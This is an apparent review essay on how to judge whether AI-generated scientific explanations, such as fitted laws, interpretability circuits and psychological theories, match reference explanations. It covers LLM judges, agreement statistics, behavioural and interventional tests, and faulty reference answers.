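The high kappa therefore means that the judge rarely confuses a poor submission with an excellent one. A third of its grades still differ from the experts', so the kappa doesn't show that any particular grade is reliable. The most important claim, that a model recovered the whole law, depends on whether the submission gets 0.75 or 1, and quadratic weights treat confusing those two grades as a minor error.

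The even spread of grades also raises the weighted kappa. If 70% of submissions deserved a 0.5 and the rest were split equally among the other three grades, the same pattern of errors would give a weighted kappa of about 0.66. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures describe the sample and not the benchmark's typical output.

They conclude that the judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This is a little generous, because they compare the judge with the experts' majority verdict, which is easier to agree with than a single expert, as it was for the German medical questions. Even with this advantage, the judge reached only the bottom of the experts' range on the scientific requirements.

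If all 45 errors went in the same direction, they would move the sample's average grade by about 0.09. That isn't enough to explain GPT-6's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the hidden laws, where GPT-6 averaged 0.72 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.59. The 0.004 gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 is far too small to be meaningful.

The study also shows why the evaluators couldn't rely on numerical fit alone. When two models proposed laws for the same real-world problem and one law fitted the data better, that law was also the more scientifically valid one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half. In nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

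These results weaken one argument for the older GPT-4o judge. Shojaee and colleagues found that methods with higher symbolic accuracy also made better predictions outside the range of their data, and took this as support for the judge. But two scores can correlate on average without correlating on individual problems. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between real-world fit and recovery of hidden laws was 0.83 across models, but only 0.06 across the problems that GPT-6 attempted. The two scores come from different versions of each problem, so the weak correlation may not be due to errors by the judge. It does show that a strong correlation between averages is weak evidence that individual verdicts are correct.

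### Algebra first, judges second

*Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, 2026) combines algebra with judges to evaluate answers to 133 research-level mathematics problems.

1. SymPy, a computer algebra library, subtracts the correct answer from the model's answer and simplifies. If the result is zero, the answer counts as correct.
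2. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each judge the remaining answers and give a short justification. The majority decides.
3. People inspect 30% of the answers that reach the judges, and their verdicts override the judges'.

Checking answers with algebra first keeps the judges from rejecting those it confirms, but it doesn't reduce false acceptances, because every wrong answer still reaches the judges. Adding numerical probing would help reduce them. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates are equivalent to their references, algebra confirms 45 of those 60, and probing refutes 30 of the 40 wrong candidates. Suppose also that the judges' majority wrongly accepts 5% of the wrong candidates it sees and wrongly rejects 10% of the right ones.

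| Procedure | Candidates that reach the judges | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Algebra, then judges | 55 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Algebra, probing, then judges | 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The real gain would probably be smaller. The pairs that algebra and probing leave unresolved are the difficult ones, so the judges will likely make errors more often on them than on a typical set. An evaluator should measure the error rates on those pairs.

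All three judges were among the fifteen systems that Snopov and Magai tested. The majority vote and the human checks limit any preference a judge has for its own answers. Snopov and Magai's procedure would also need changes to handle scientific laws, because subtracting one formula from another doesn't work when the constants are fitted. The evaluator would first have to fit the candidate's constants to the reference, or use placeholders and accept the problems they cause.

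### What one verdict on the whole equation misses

Hu and colleagues object to judging an equation as a single unit. Their benchmark, ClosureBench, has 60 tasks in which everything about a physical system is known except one algebraic relation. In one task, a chemical flows through a heated channel, and the hidden relation gives the rate at which it reacts:

S = −0.025 × C/(C + 0.5) × e^((T − 300)/20)

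Here C is the concentration and T is the temperature in kelvin. The minus sign means that the reaction uses up the chemical. Suppose a candidate has 1 − e^(−2C) in place of C/(C + 0.5). Both expressions are roughly 2C when C is small and level off at 1 when C is large, but at C = 0.5 they give 0.63 and 0.50. The candidate is the wrong equation and its predictions are quite inaccurate, but it correctly implies that the reaction rate is proportional to concentration at low concentrations, levels off at high ones, and rises exponentially with heat. A verdict of "not equivalent" puts it in the same category as a formula that gets none of this right.

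Such verdicts also do little to distinguish between systems when almost every candidate fails, which is why Hu and colleagues cite the 7.75%. They leave symbolic accuracy out of ClosureBench and use two separate measures, numerical error and a "mechanism insight" score based on the written report that accompanies the equation.

Before running any system, researchers approve a fixed list of properties for each hidden relation, covering which variables matter, the direction of their effects, how they interact and what happens at the extremes. GPT-OSS-120B extracts the claims from the report and compares them with the properties. A claim scores 1 if it fully recovers a property, 0.5 if it recovers part of it or omits an important condition, and 0 if it doesn't recover it or contradicts it. Software then pairs claims with properties, using each at most once, to get the highest possible total,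 W:

mechanism insight = 2W / (number of claims + number of properties)

Suppose the list for the heated channel has three properties: proportional at low concentration, saturating at high concentration, and exponential in temperature. A report correctly states the two about concentration, says only that heat speeds up the reaction, and adds a false claim about the flow. W is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Adding three true claims that aren't on the list would lower the score to 5/10. Like DiscoveryBench's match score, this measure can therefore penalise a correct addition.

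Insight and accuracy don't always go together. Hu and colleagues' own system solved 41.7% of tasks to within 1% under familiar conditions with Qwen3.6, and 39.4% with Kimi K2.6. But its reports scored higher for insight with Kimi K2.6, at 0.47 compared with 0.38.

Because the score depends on the report, a system could describe saturation correctly but submit an equation that never saturates. An evaluator can check many of these properties directly by computing the equation's limits and slopes. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' judge runs a submitted law on chosen inputs to see whether the output keeps rising or stays within bounds.

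To calibrate the judge, two authors independently scored 150 claim-property pairs. They agreed on 92.7% of the pairs and resolved their disagreements on the rest. The judge matched their final scores on 88.0% of pairs. Most of its errors were off by one level, and it never gave full credit to an entirely unrelated claim.

These are raw percentages, however, and most possible pairs of a claim and a property don't match. If a report makes eight claims and the list has eight properties, there are 64 pairs, of which perhaps eight are real matches. A judge that always answered 0 would be right on 56, or 87.5%. Unless the 150 pairs included a much larger share of real matches, agreement of 88.0% is weak evidence that the judge can recognise a mechanism. Either kappa or the share of real matches that the judge found would be much more informative.

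## Can running the explanations replace reading them?

Evaluators can find out that two formulas differ without a judge, by putting the same numbers into both. Many explanations in words also make predictions, so evaluators can test them in a similar way. They can turn both explanations into programs and compare the outputs. They can give each explanation to a second language model and score its predictions. Or they can change one part of the system being explained and see whether each explanation predicts the result.

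### Turning explanations into programs

An early benchmark of this kind, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), contains more than 2,000 small functions. An AI agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and has to explain the rule. Some functions take numbers and some rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a neural network, for example by responding to words about road transport or by turning a country's name into its capital's.

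For a numeric function f, the agent writes a program g as well as a description. Schwettmann and colleagues run both on inputs from −128 to 128 and calculate

error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

The explanation passes if the error is below 0.1. For functions on strings of letters, the outputs have to match exactly on ten test inputs.

The numeric test is easier to pass than it sounds. One of the functions stays at 9.7 until around x = 5.7, where it drops steeply to 0.7 and stays there. GPT-4's program puts the drop between −6 and 0, so at x = 3 it returns 0.7 when the true value is 9.7. But the program and the function disagree on only about one input in twenty, so with evenly spaced inputs the error is about 0.04 and the program passes. A judge that read "the drop is centred on 5.7" next to "the drop ends at 0" would have had a good chance of catching the mistake.

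A description in words can't run by itself, so Schwettmann and colleagues trained a second, small model to test it. The model is given the description and three input-output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions, and picks the pair that fits. Given "Maps countries to capitals", it should pick "Germany, Berlin" over "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red". It answers ten such questions for each function. When given the true description, it picked the right pair at least 95% of the time. Its scores for GPT-4's descriptions also correlated closely with those of people who did the same task (0.90 and 0.89 for the two kinds of function tested).

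They had also tried asking GPT-4 directly whether two descriptions agree. It judged a function responding to "road transportation" to be the same as one responding to "transportation". A question with the word "boat" would separate them, since a boat is transport but doesn't travel by road. But the ten questions help only if some wrong options are things like boats, and the benchmark draws its wrong options at random.

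An inaccurate description can also score well on the questions. On string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 82%, where guessing would give 33%, but its programs reproduced only 23% of the functions. Some functions had an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America. Only two of the ten questions covered the exception, so an agent that missed it could still get the other eight right. The agents nearly always missed it, yet descriptions of functions with exceptions scored slightly higher than descriptions of those without.

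### Predictions from a second model

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a second model learns from an explanation. It has ten simulated systems, such as a spreading disease or a population of predators and prey.

1. A "scientist" agent runs ten experiments on a system.
2. It writes an explanation of what it found, within a length limit.
3. A "novice" model, always GPT-4o, reads the explanation and predicts new outcomes without seeing any data.
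4. The novice's error is compared with the error from always predicting the average outcome, and the difference is rescaled by how much outcomes vary.

A score of zero means the novice did no better than predicting the average, and a negative score means it did better. Novices generally did worse than the scientists who had run the experiments. Explanations helped novices predict the growth of animals but did little to help them predict moral judgements.

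The novice's predictions also depend on what it already knows. Whatever the explanation says, GPT-4o can guess that a sea cow's growth is fast at first and then levels off, so an evaluator should also test a novice that gets no explanation. The scores are also noisy. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which used the same benchmark, reports "very high variance results" for this measure.

Gandhi and colleagues score an explanation against real outcomes, not a reference explanation. To test equivalence, an evaluator could give the candidate and reference explanations to the same novice, ask the same questions after each, and compare the two answers to each question. Comparing only average errors would miss the difference between two explanations that lead to errors equally often but on different questions.

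Researchers use a similar test for descriptions of features inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only a few texts. In detection scoring, a second model is given a feature's description and a mixture of texts, and it predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it does the same for single highlighted words. In simulation, an older method, it predicts how strongly each word activates the feature. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. The correlation with human scores was 0.59 for detection, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.60 for simulation.

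Detection largely avoids one weakness of judges, their sensitivity to wording. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means a feature always gets the same score, and a value near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. The table gives the values for two language models.

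| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the description | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |
| The random sample of activating texts | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| The collection the texts came from | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |

Rewording a description barely affects its detection score, but testing it on a new sample of texts can change the score a lot. The ten best-scoring features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another, even though the average score hardly changed. Some features may be specific to one kind of text, but van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two general collections of web pages. Anyone comparing two descriptions should therefore test both on the same large set of texts.

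Detailed descriptions also tend to score lower on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers describe 27 features after testing their own prompts and altering the features' activity. The researchers' descriptions averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for those from a standard automatic tool. For one feature, the tool's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the researchers' description, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another, the researchers wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This description scored 55%. It describes the feature's effect on the output, but detection only tests how well a description identifies the texts that activate the feature.

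Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that qualifications confuse the scoring model. That seems plausible for the first example, and a stronger scorer than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have handled the qualifications better. Some of the experts' descriptions may also have been wrong, since there was no known answer to check them against.

A low score may also be due to the feature rather than its description. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) test features without using descriptions. They show people or a model five texts, four of which activate a feature, and ask which one doesn't. People got 64% right, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. If nobody can find the odd one out for a feature, a better description of it may not exist.

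### AutoCog: the same theories run and read

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, tested theories both by running them and by having a judge read them. Their system, AutoCog, studies how people choose between two products rated by several experts. Each expert's rating is a cue, and each cue has a validity, the stated probability that it points to the better product. Psychologists have several named strategies for this task:

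- Take-the-best goes through the cues from most to least valid and follows the first one that differs between the products.
- Tallying counts how many cues favour each product.
- Weighted additive adds up the ratings after multiplying each by its validity.

AutoCog keeps two competing theories, each with a description in words and a program that predicts choices. In every cycle, agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro design experiments for which the theories predict different choices, collect choices, and compare them with each theory's simulated choices. They then revise or replace the weaker theory.

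To see whether AutoCog can find a known answer, Jagadish and colleagues generated choices from one of the three strategies and started the system with the other two. They ran it for five cycles and repeated this five times per strategy. They then simulated 500 people under each theory on 24 pairs of products and calculated the share who chose product B. The error is the average squared difference between a theory's shares and the true strategy's shares.

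| Theory | Error |
|---|---|
| Starting theories | 0.066 |
| All recovered theories, two per run | 0.013 |
| Better of the two in each run | 0.0025 |
| True strategy | 0.0006 |

The true strategy has some error because two simulations of 500 people differ slightly by chance. The gap between 0.0025 and 0.0006 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so Jagadish and colleagues call the best theories indistinguishable from the truth.

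This is a little generous. With only 15 runs, the test could easily miss a real difference. An error of 0.0025 corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points in the share choosing B, compared with two and a half for the true strategy. The researchers also chose the better theory in each run by comparing the theories with the right answer, which nobody has when studying real people. If the better theories average 0.0025 and all the theories average 0.013, the others average about 0.024, or a typical gap of 15 points.

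The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each theory's description and code alongside those of the true strategy. It rated how similar their decision rules were from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the same rule, 0.5 a recognisable variant and 0 an unrelated mechanism. It was instructed to ignore wording and parameter values. Each theory's score was the average of three ratings, and the mean score across theories was 0.70.

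AutoCog's mechanism score of 0.70 is an average over all 30 recovered theories, but its behavioural error of 0.0025 covers only the better 15, so the two figures don't show that it got the behaviour right but only 70% of the mechanism. The error for all 30 is 0.013. The better 15 could all have scored a perfect 1 on mechanism if the other 15 averaged 0.39. The published standard error implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the theories can't all have been close to 0.70.

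Jagadish and colleagues also report no comparison between the judge's scores and expert ratings, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the system that wrote the theories. The scores look sensible in one published series of four examples. The judge gave 1.00 to an exact copy of take-the-best, 1.00 to a version with more random errors, 0.83 to a version with a less predictable choice at the end, and 0.17 to a theory of near-random guessing. Four examples are too few to show whether a 0.70 from the judge is equivalent to a 0.70 from an expert.

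Running the explanations and reading them gave slightly different results when the data were noisy. When the researchers replaced half of the choices with coin flips, the error stayed about the same, at 0.011, but the judge's score fell to 0.60, a drop small enough to be chance. When they replaced three quarters, the error rose to 0.029 and the score fell to 0.53.

### One formula, several strategies

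Jagadish and colleagues then ran AutoCog on 250 people recruited online. Its winning theory is weighted additive with each validity raised to a power that differs from person to person. Suppose the validities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Product A has a good rating on the first cue only, and product B has good ratings on the other two.

| Exponent | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B |
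| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | B |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 | B |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.343 + 0.216 = 0.559 | A |

With an exponent of 0, every cue counts equally and the formula is tallying. With an exponent of 1, it is weighted additive. On this pair, the choice switches to A at an exponent of about 2.15 and matches take-the-best from there on. Matching take-the-best on every pair requires a larger exponent. For example, suppose the cue validities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and product A has only the first cue while B has the other three. Take-the-best gives A, but the formula still gives B with an exponent of 3 (1.07 against 0.73) and gives A with an exponent of 5.

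The formula predicted people's choices well. Its error was 0.0097 on AutoCog's ten experiments. On a 2014 study, its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for weighted additive and 0.076 for take-the-best.

With a high enough exponent, the theory and take-the-best predict the same choices but describe different processes. Someone who follows take-the-best looks at one cue at a time and stops early, while someone who follows the formula weighs every cue, even though the weaker ones never change the result. Choices alone can't show which process a person used, but a record of which ratings they looked at might.

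The main objection to replacing a judge with a behavioural test is that different explanations can predict the same behaviour, and AutoCog supplies more cases. One of its test strategies, perseveration, ignores the products and repeats the previous choice. Another, alternation, switches every time. If the first choice is random, half of the simulated people choose B on each pair under either strategy, just as they would if they flipped a coin. A coin-flipping theory would therefore have an error of about 0.001 against either strategy, lower than the errors of the theories AutoCog recovered for perseveration (0.005) and alternation (0.003). Jagadish and colleagues had to inspect the theories by hand, and found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs for each strategy.

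In this example, looking at consecutive choices is a better test because it separates the three strategies. Other cases are harder. In a separate set of runs, AutoCog reproduced perseverating behaviour all three times, but only two of the three programs used the previous choice. A fixed preference for one button can produce the same behaviour without that mechanism, since a person who always presses A also repeats every choice.

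In another experiment, on ratings with more than two levels, AutoCog ended up with two theories that had the same error, 0.018. In the first, an extra point matters less when a rating is already high. In the second, people treat every rating as either good enough or not. Jagadish and colleagues chose the first, partly because the second predicted a nearly even split on 54% of the pairs. They then tested the first theory on 150 new participants. For example, product A might have ratings of 1 and 4 where product B has 0 and 5, with everything else equal. The theory predicts that people will prefer A, because the step from 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 4 to 5. Participants chose the product that, like A, was better at the low end 58% of the time.

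But someone who accepts any rating above zero would also choose A. The follow-up compared the winning theory with the three older strategies but not with its closest rival, so it is stronger evidence for the new behaviour than for the proposed mechanism.

### Changing the parts

A person who repeats the last choice and one who always prefers A behave identically until someone makes them press B once. The first will then keep pressing B, and the second will go back to A. Interventions like this can distinguish mechanisms that behave the same on ordinary inputs.

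In a neural network, researchers can intervene on almost anything. Suppose a small network takes two yes-or-no inputs and answers yes if exactly one of them is yes. One explanation is that it works out whether at least one input is yes and whether both are, then answers yes if the first holds and the second doesn't. It also claims that a certain group of neurons represents "both are yes". An interchange intervention tests this claim as follows:

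1. Run the network on a source input, (yes, yes), and record the activity of those neurons.
2. Run it on a base input, (yes, no), but replace the activity of those neurons with the recording.
3. Make the same change in the explanation. For the base input, "at least one" is yes. With "both" also set to yes, the predicted answer is no.
4. Check whether the network also answers no.

Without the intervention, the network would answer yes to (yes, no). If it still answers yes with the intervention, the neurons don't do what the explanation claims. Repeating this with other inputs and other steps gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions where the network and the explanation give the same answer. If they agree on every intervention, researchers call the explanation a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler account whose parts have the same effects.

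A rival explanation could be that the network checks whether only the first input is yes and whether only the second is, then answers yes if either holds. It makes the same predictions for all four ordinary inputs. But if the same neurons represent "only the second is yes" under this explanation, the intervention changes nothing, because that statement is false for both (yes, yes) and (yes, no). The rival explanation then predicts yes where the first explanation predicts no, so the experiment can refute one of them.

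However, an explanation's author can usually search for neurons that fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possibility. For the exactly-one-yes task, they used a network with two layers of three neurons each. Two candidate algorithms both passed every interchange intervention, using different assignments of neurons to steps, and each algorithm passed with more than one assignment.

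Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they started from circuits instead of algorithms. Several circuits reproduced the network's answers without error, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. So a perfect interventional score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits, and two explanations with perfect scores aren't necessarily equivalent.

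These networks are tiny, and it isn't clear how well the result extends to larger ones. An explanation of a harder task has to meet more constraints, but a larger network has more places to look for one. Researchers usually can't try every intervention on a large network, so they estimate the accuracy from a random sample. Some methods also allow a step to be spread across many neurons, which is more realistic but adds even more possible matches to the search.

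Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that passes the tests will do. That standard is reasonable for using an explanation, but meeting it doesn't show whether a candidate recovered the reference explanation. An evaluator who wants to know that could require both explanations to specify the neurons in advance, then look for interventions for which the two predict different results.

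Sun and Toneva compare the internal activity of two networks directly. This method doesn't need written explanations, but it can't show whether a particular paragraph describes either network correctly.

### What running an explanation costs

Someone has to translate an explanation into a program before running it, and the program may not match the words. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog checks whether each program runs and predicts the data, but not whether it implements the theory it comes with. For example, according to the description of their winning theory, a large exponent "strongly amplifies the most valid cues". But validities are below 1, so a large exponent shrinks all of them, and shrinks the highest least.

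In the program, smaller scores also make choices more random. Suppose product A has the cue with validity 0.9 and product B has no good ratings. With the program's consistency setting at 5 and no careless errors, a person with an exponent of 1 chooses A 99% of the time, while a person with an exponent of 10 chooses it only 85% of the time. So the program predicts that people who rely most heavily on the best cue choose less consistently. The verbal theory doesn't imply this, so if the program failed a test for that reason, researchers would wrongly blame the theory.

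Choosing good test inputs also takes work. If every cue has the same validity, weighted additive and tallying always make the same predictions, so AutoCog rules out such experiments. Before collecting data, it normally simulates both theories to look for an experiment that would separate them with 25 participants. When Jagadish and colleagues used random experiments instead, AutoCog still recovered take-the-best in three runs out of three. But it never recovered perseveration, which it had found in three runs with its own designs, or a strategy that follows the least valid cue first, which it had found in two.

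Some explanations can't be run until someone adds missing details. To turn "the rate saturates" into a program, a programmer has to choose a formula, so the result tests that choice along with the explanation. Two explanations of the same system may also divide it into parts that don't match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that circuits aren't the only way to model a network's internal mechanism. Researchers in the 1990s described some networks as finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states as they read a sentence. An evaluator can run a circuit and a finite-state machine on the same sentences, but may find no step in one that corresponds to a step in the other.

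Explanations without numbers can still predict the direction of a change. In the earlier example of SGK1, the reference puts MYCL at the end of the causal chain, after STAT3, and the reversed version puts it at the start. If a biologist adds MYCL, the reversed version predicts more STAT3, while the reference gives no reason to expect a change in STAT3. Nobody has to do the experiment, because the question is whether the predictions match, not which explanation is true.

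A language model could answer a list of such what-if questions from each explanation separately, and software could compare the answers. The model would still have to read the explanations, but each question is much narrower than "are these equivalent?". That may help, because in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, GPT-6 Luna was far better at predicting the effect of a specified change than at rating explanations for correctness. But the questions have to cover every step, since two explanations can agree on ten interventions and differ on the eleventh.

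### Checking the code and data

A written explanation may also misreport the experiments behind it, and a judge can't discover this from the text. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system for checking research on the mechanisms of neural networks. It reads the report, inspects the code and data, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new models or inputs. In one project, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but rerunning the work gave 0.72. The figures differed because the agent had used only some of the examples.

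Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checks and caught 67 of the 87 failures the reviewers had found. It also raised 51 issues that they had missed. Versions that were given only the report, or the code without a way to run it, agreed with the reviewers about 45% of the time on average and marked too many items as failures.

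The evidence is limited because the three reviewers also wrote the paper, and only one of them reviewed each project. MechEvalAgent counted an item as failed if any of its three runs failed it, which helps it catch real failures but also makes it report more failures overall. The reviewers still rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5. Its checks test whether the evidence supports an explanation, so a candidate could pass all of them and still describe a different mechanism from the reference.

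## What if the reference is wrong, or the judge already knows it?

A judge that compares two texts perfectly will still give misleading scores if the reference is wrong. It will also give high scores to a system that has discovered nothing but memorized the reference during training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems when they tested an AI agent on circuits that researchers had already explained.

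The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, analyses one component of a circuit at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. It can see which words an attention head attends to and which next words a component makes more likely, and it can replace a component's output with its output from another prompt. It proposes and tests hypotheses until it settles on an explanation, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the components by function and describes each group.

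GPT-5, the judge, reads one of the agent's explanations and matches it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The last two columns of the table give the scores that two judges would get without reading the explanation. One picks a description at random, and the other always picks the description that covers the most components.

| What the network has to do | Network | Components | Descriptions | Random pick | Same pick every time |
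|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient when one of two people gives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 | 6 | 17% | 22% |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 14% | 29% |
| Complete a war's end year with one after its start year | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Give the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 | 3 | 33% | 41% |
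| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 25% | 63% |

Haklay and colleagues report three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of single-component explanations that the judge matches to the right description.
- Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the descriptions of groups. For each of the agent's groups, it takes the share of components for which the judge's choice is right, then averages over the groups.
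- Component assignment accuracy doesn't use the judge. Software pairs the agent's groups with the experts' groups, one to one, in the way that gives the most overlap, and counts the share of components that end up in the right place.

In the acronym circuit, for example, the experts sort the eight heads into groups of four, three and one. Suppose the agent puts the single head in with the four and gets everything else right. Cluster functionality accuracy is then (4/5 + 3/3)/2, or 90%, and component assignment accuracy is 7/8, or 88%. If the agent instead put each head in its own group and described all eight correctly, cluster functionality accuracy would be 100%, but component assignment accuracy would be 3/8, or 38%.

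The team calls the agent competitive with human analyses, although it usually didn't match them perfectly. A simpler system that got a fixed set of experimental results and wrote each explanation in one step did about as well.

### What the menu gives away

The same accuracy can mean very different things on different circuits. If we correct for guessing as Cohen's kappa does, an accuracy of 70% becomes 0.65 with seven descriptions and 0.40 with two. On the end-year circuit, always giving the same answer scores 67%, so an accuracy of 70% is barely better.

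Even these baselines may be too low. The end-year circuit has four MLPs and eight attention heads, and one description covers all the MLPs while the other covers all the heads. The agent has access to the type of component it is explaining, so any explanation that mentions attention gives the judge the answer.

The agent also has information about where in the sentence each component acts. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the recipient, one of the six groups of heads acts just after the giver's first mention, two act at the second mention, and three act at the end. A judge that picked at random among the descriptions for the right position would be correct for 8.5 of the 18 heads on average, or 47%, compared with 17% if it picked among all six descriptions.

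Matching an explanation to the closest description on a menu also hides errors in the explanation. The team published the agent's full account of head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), which the experts call a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent correctly found that the head attends to the recipient and makes that name more likely. But it added that the head works only for human names and carries information about position rather than identity, which is hard to reconcile with copying a name. "Name mover" is still the closest of the six descriptions, so the explanation would presumably get full marks. A judge that graded it against the reference alone, as in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, could have taken off half a point.

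Haklay and colleagues don't print the judge's prompt. They describe its task as choosing one description for each explanation, and they mention neither a "none of these" option nor any human check of GPT-5's choices. If the judge had to choose one, it would have matched even a worthless explanation to a description, and some of those matches would have been correct by chance.

Adding "none of these" would probably help, but less when the descriptions resemble each other. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on questions with every correct choice removed and "none of the above" added. When the wrong choices came from unrelated questions, the models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. When the wrong choices were the ones that originally came with each question, the models picked it 79% to 88% of the time on one dataset and only 7% to 37% of the time on another,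 drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases.

Descriptions of parts of the same circuit can be very similar. Two of the seven descriptions for Pythia-160M share their first two sentences and differ mainly in whether the head suppresses the right name or the wrong one. Under menu matching, an explanation that captures the suppression but omits which name is suppressed could therefore easily lose all credit.

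### Faults in the references

According to its published description, head 2.6 in Pythia-160M copies information from the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token (a word or part of a word) received the most attention in only 42% of them.

That doesn't make the description plainly false. A head that attended to words at random would pick out the previous word far less often in all but the shortest passages, and this head might be more consistent on the sentences that the original study used. The label "previous-token head" describes a tendency. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), whose paper *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* is the source of this circuit, measured how strongly heads play several other roles on a continuous scale. They also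 found that a head can lose its role during training while another takes over. A reference that names one role for each head leaves out the strength of the role and the stage of training.

The circuit for recalling what is in a box has a larger problem. The experts describe 40 of its 64 components as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay's team ran three tests on each of these attention heads, using 500 prompts. They checked whether the head attends most to the right object, and whether its output favours a wrong object from the prompt. They also replaced its output with its output on another prompt to see whether the right answer became more likely, which would suggest that the head had been making that answer less likely.

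| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output favours a wrong object | Right answer more likely after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 40 | 40% | 25% | 11% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads give the right object the most attention in more than half of the prompts. The description fits head 15.5 well, but not head 24.5, whose output usually favours a wrong object. The third test's results are more favourable to the experts, since even for the worst head, replacing the output helped in fewer than a fifth of cases. The description may still be reasonable for the group, because many weak and unreliable contributions can add up to the right answer.

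But an evaluator who scores each head separately can't rely on that. If the description is wrong for 14 of the 28 heads that fail the attention test, an agent that explained every head correctly could score as low as 50 out of 64, or 78%, while one that called every head in the group a value fetcher would lose no points.

Later research can also make a reference outdated. The original study of GPT-2 Small's recipient circuit described head 10.7 as a "negative name mover", which lowers the probability of the names it attends to, and suggested that it might keep the model from being overconfident. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely to be repeated. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it suppresses a second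 "love", which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on general text.

The older description holds for sentences about giving, but it is narrower than copy suppression. An agent that rediscovered copy suppression would have improved on the reference, yet a judge that accepted only the reference's account would mark the agent down. The menu for Pythia-160M lists "negative name mover" and "negative copy suppression" as separate answers, although, given the GPT-2 Small result, they may be two names for one function.

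### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge's knowledge of the subject might lead it to overrule a faulty reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They told 13 judges to mark candidates by the reference they were given, whatever it was. Half of the candidates agreed with that reference.

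On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%, and most of the drop came from judges rejecting candidates that matched the wrong reference. Plausible wrong references, which are more like the faults in published circuits, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 77.1%. GPT-5 followed the reference much better, with 95.3% accuracy on random wrong references and 98.1% on plausible ones.

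Newer models may not all behave like GPT-5. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem could grow with stronger models, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest drop in one of its tests of conflict between a text and a model's own knowledge. Its direct evidence about judging is much more limited. In a comparison with human verdicts on 50 examples, GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge.

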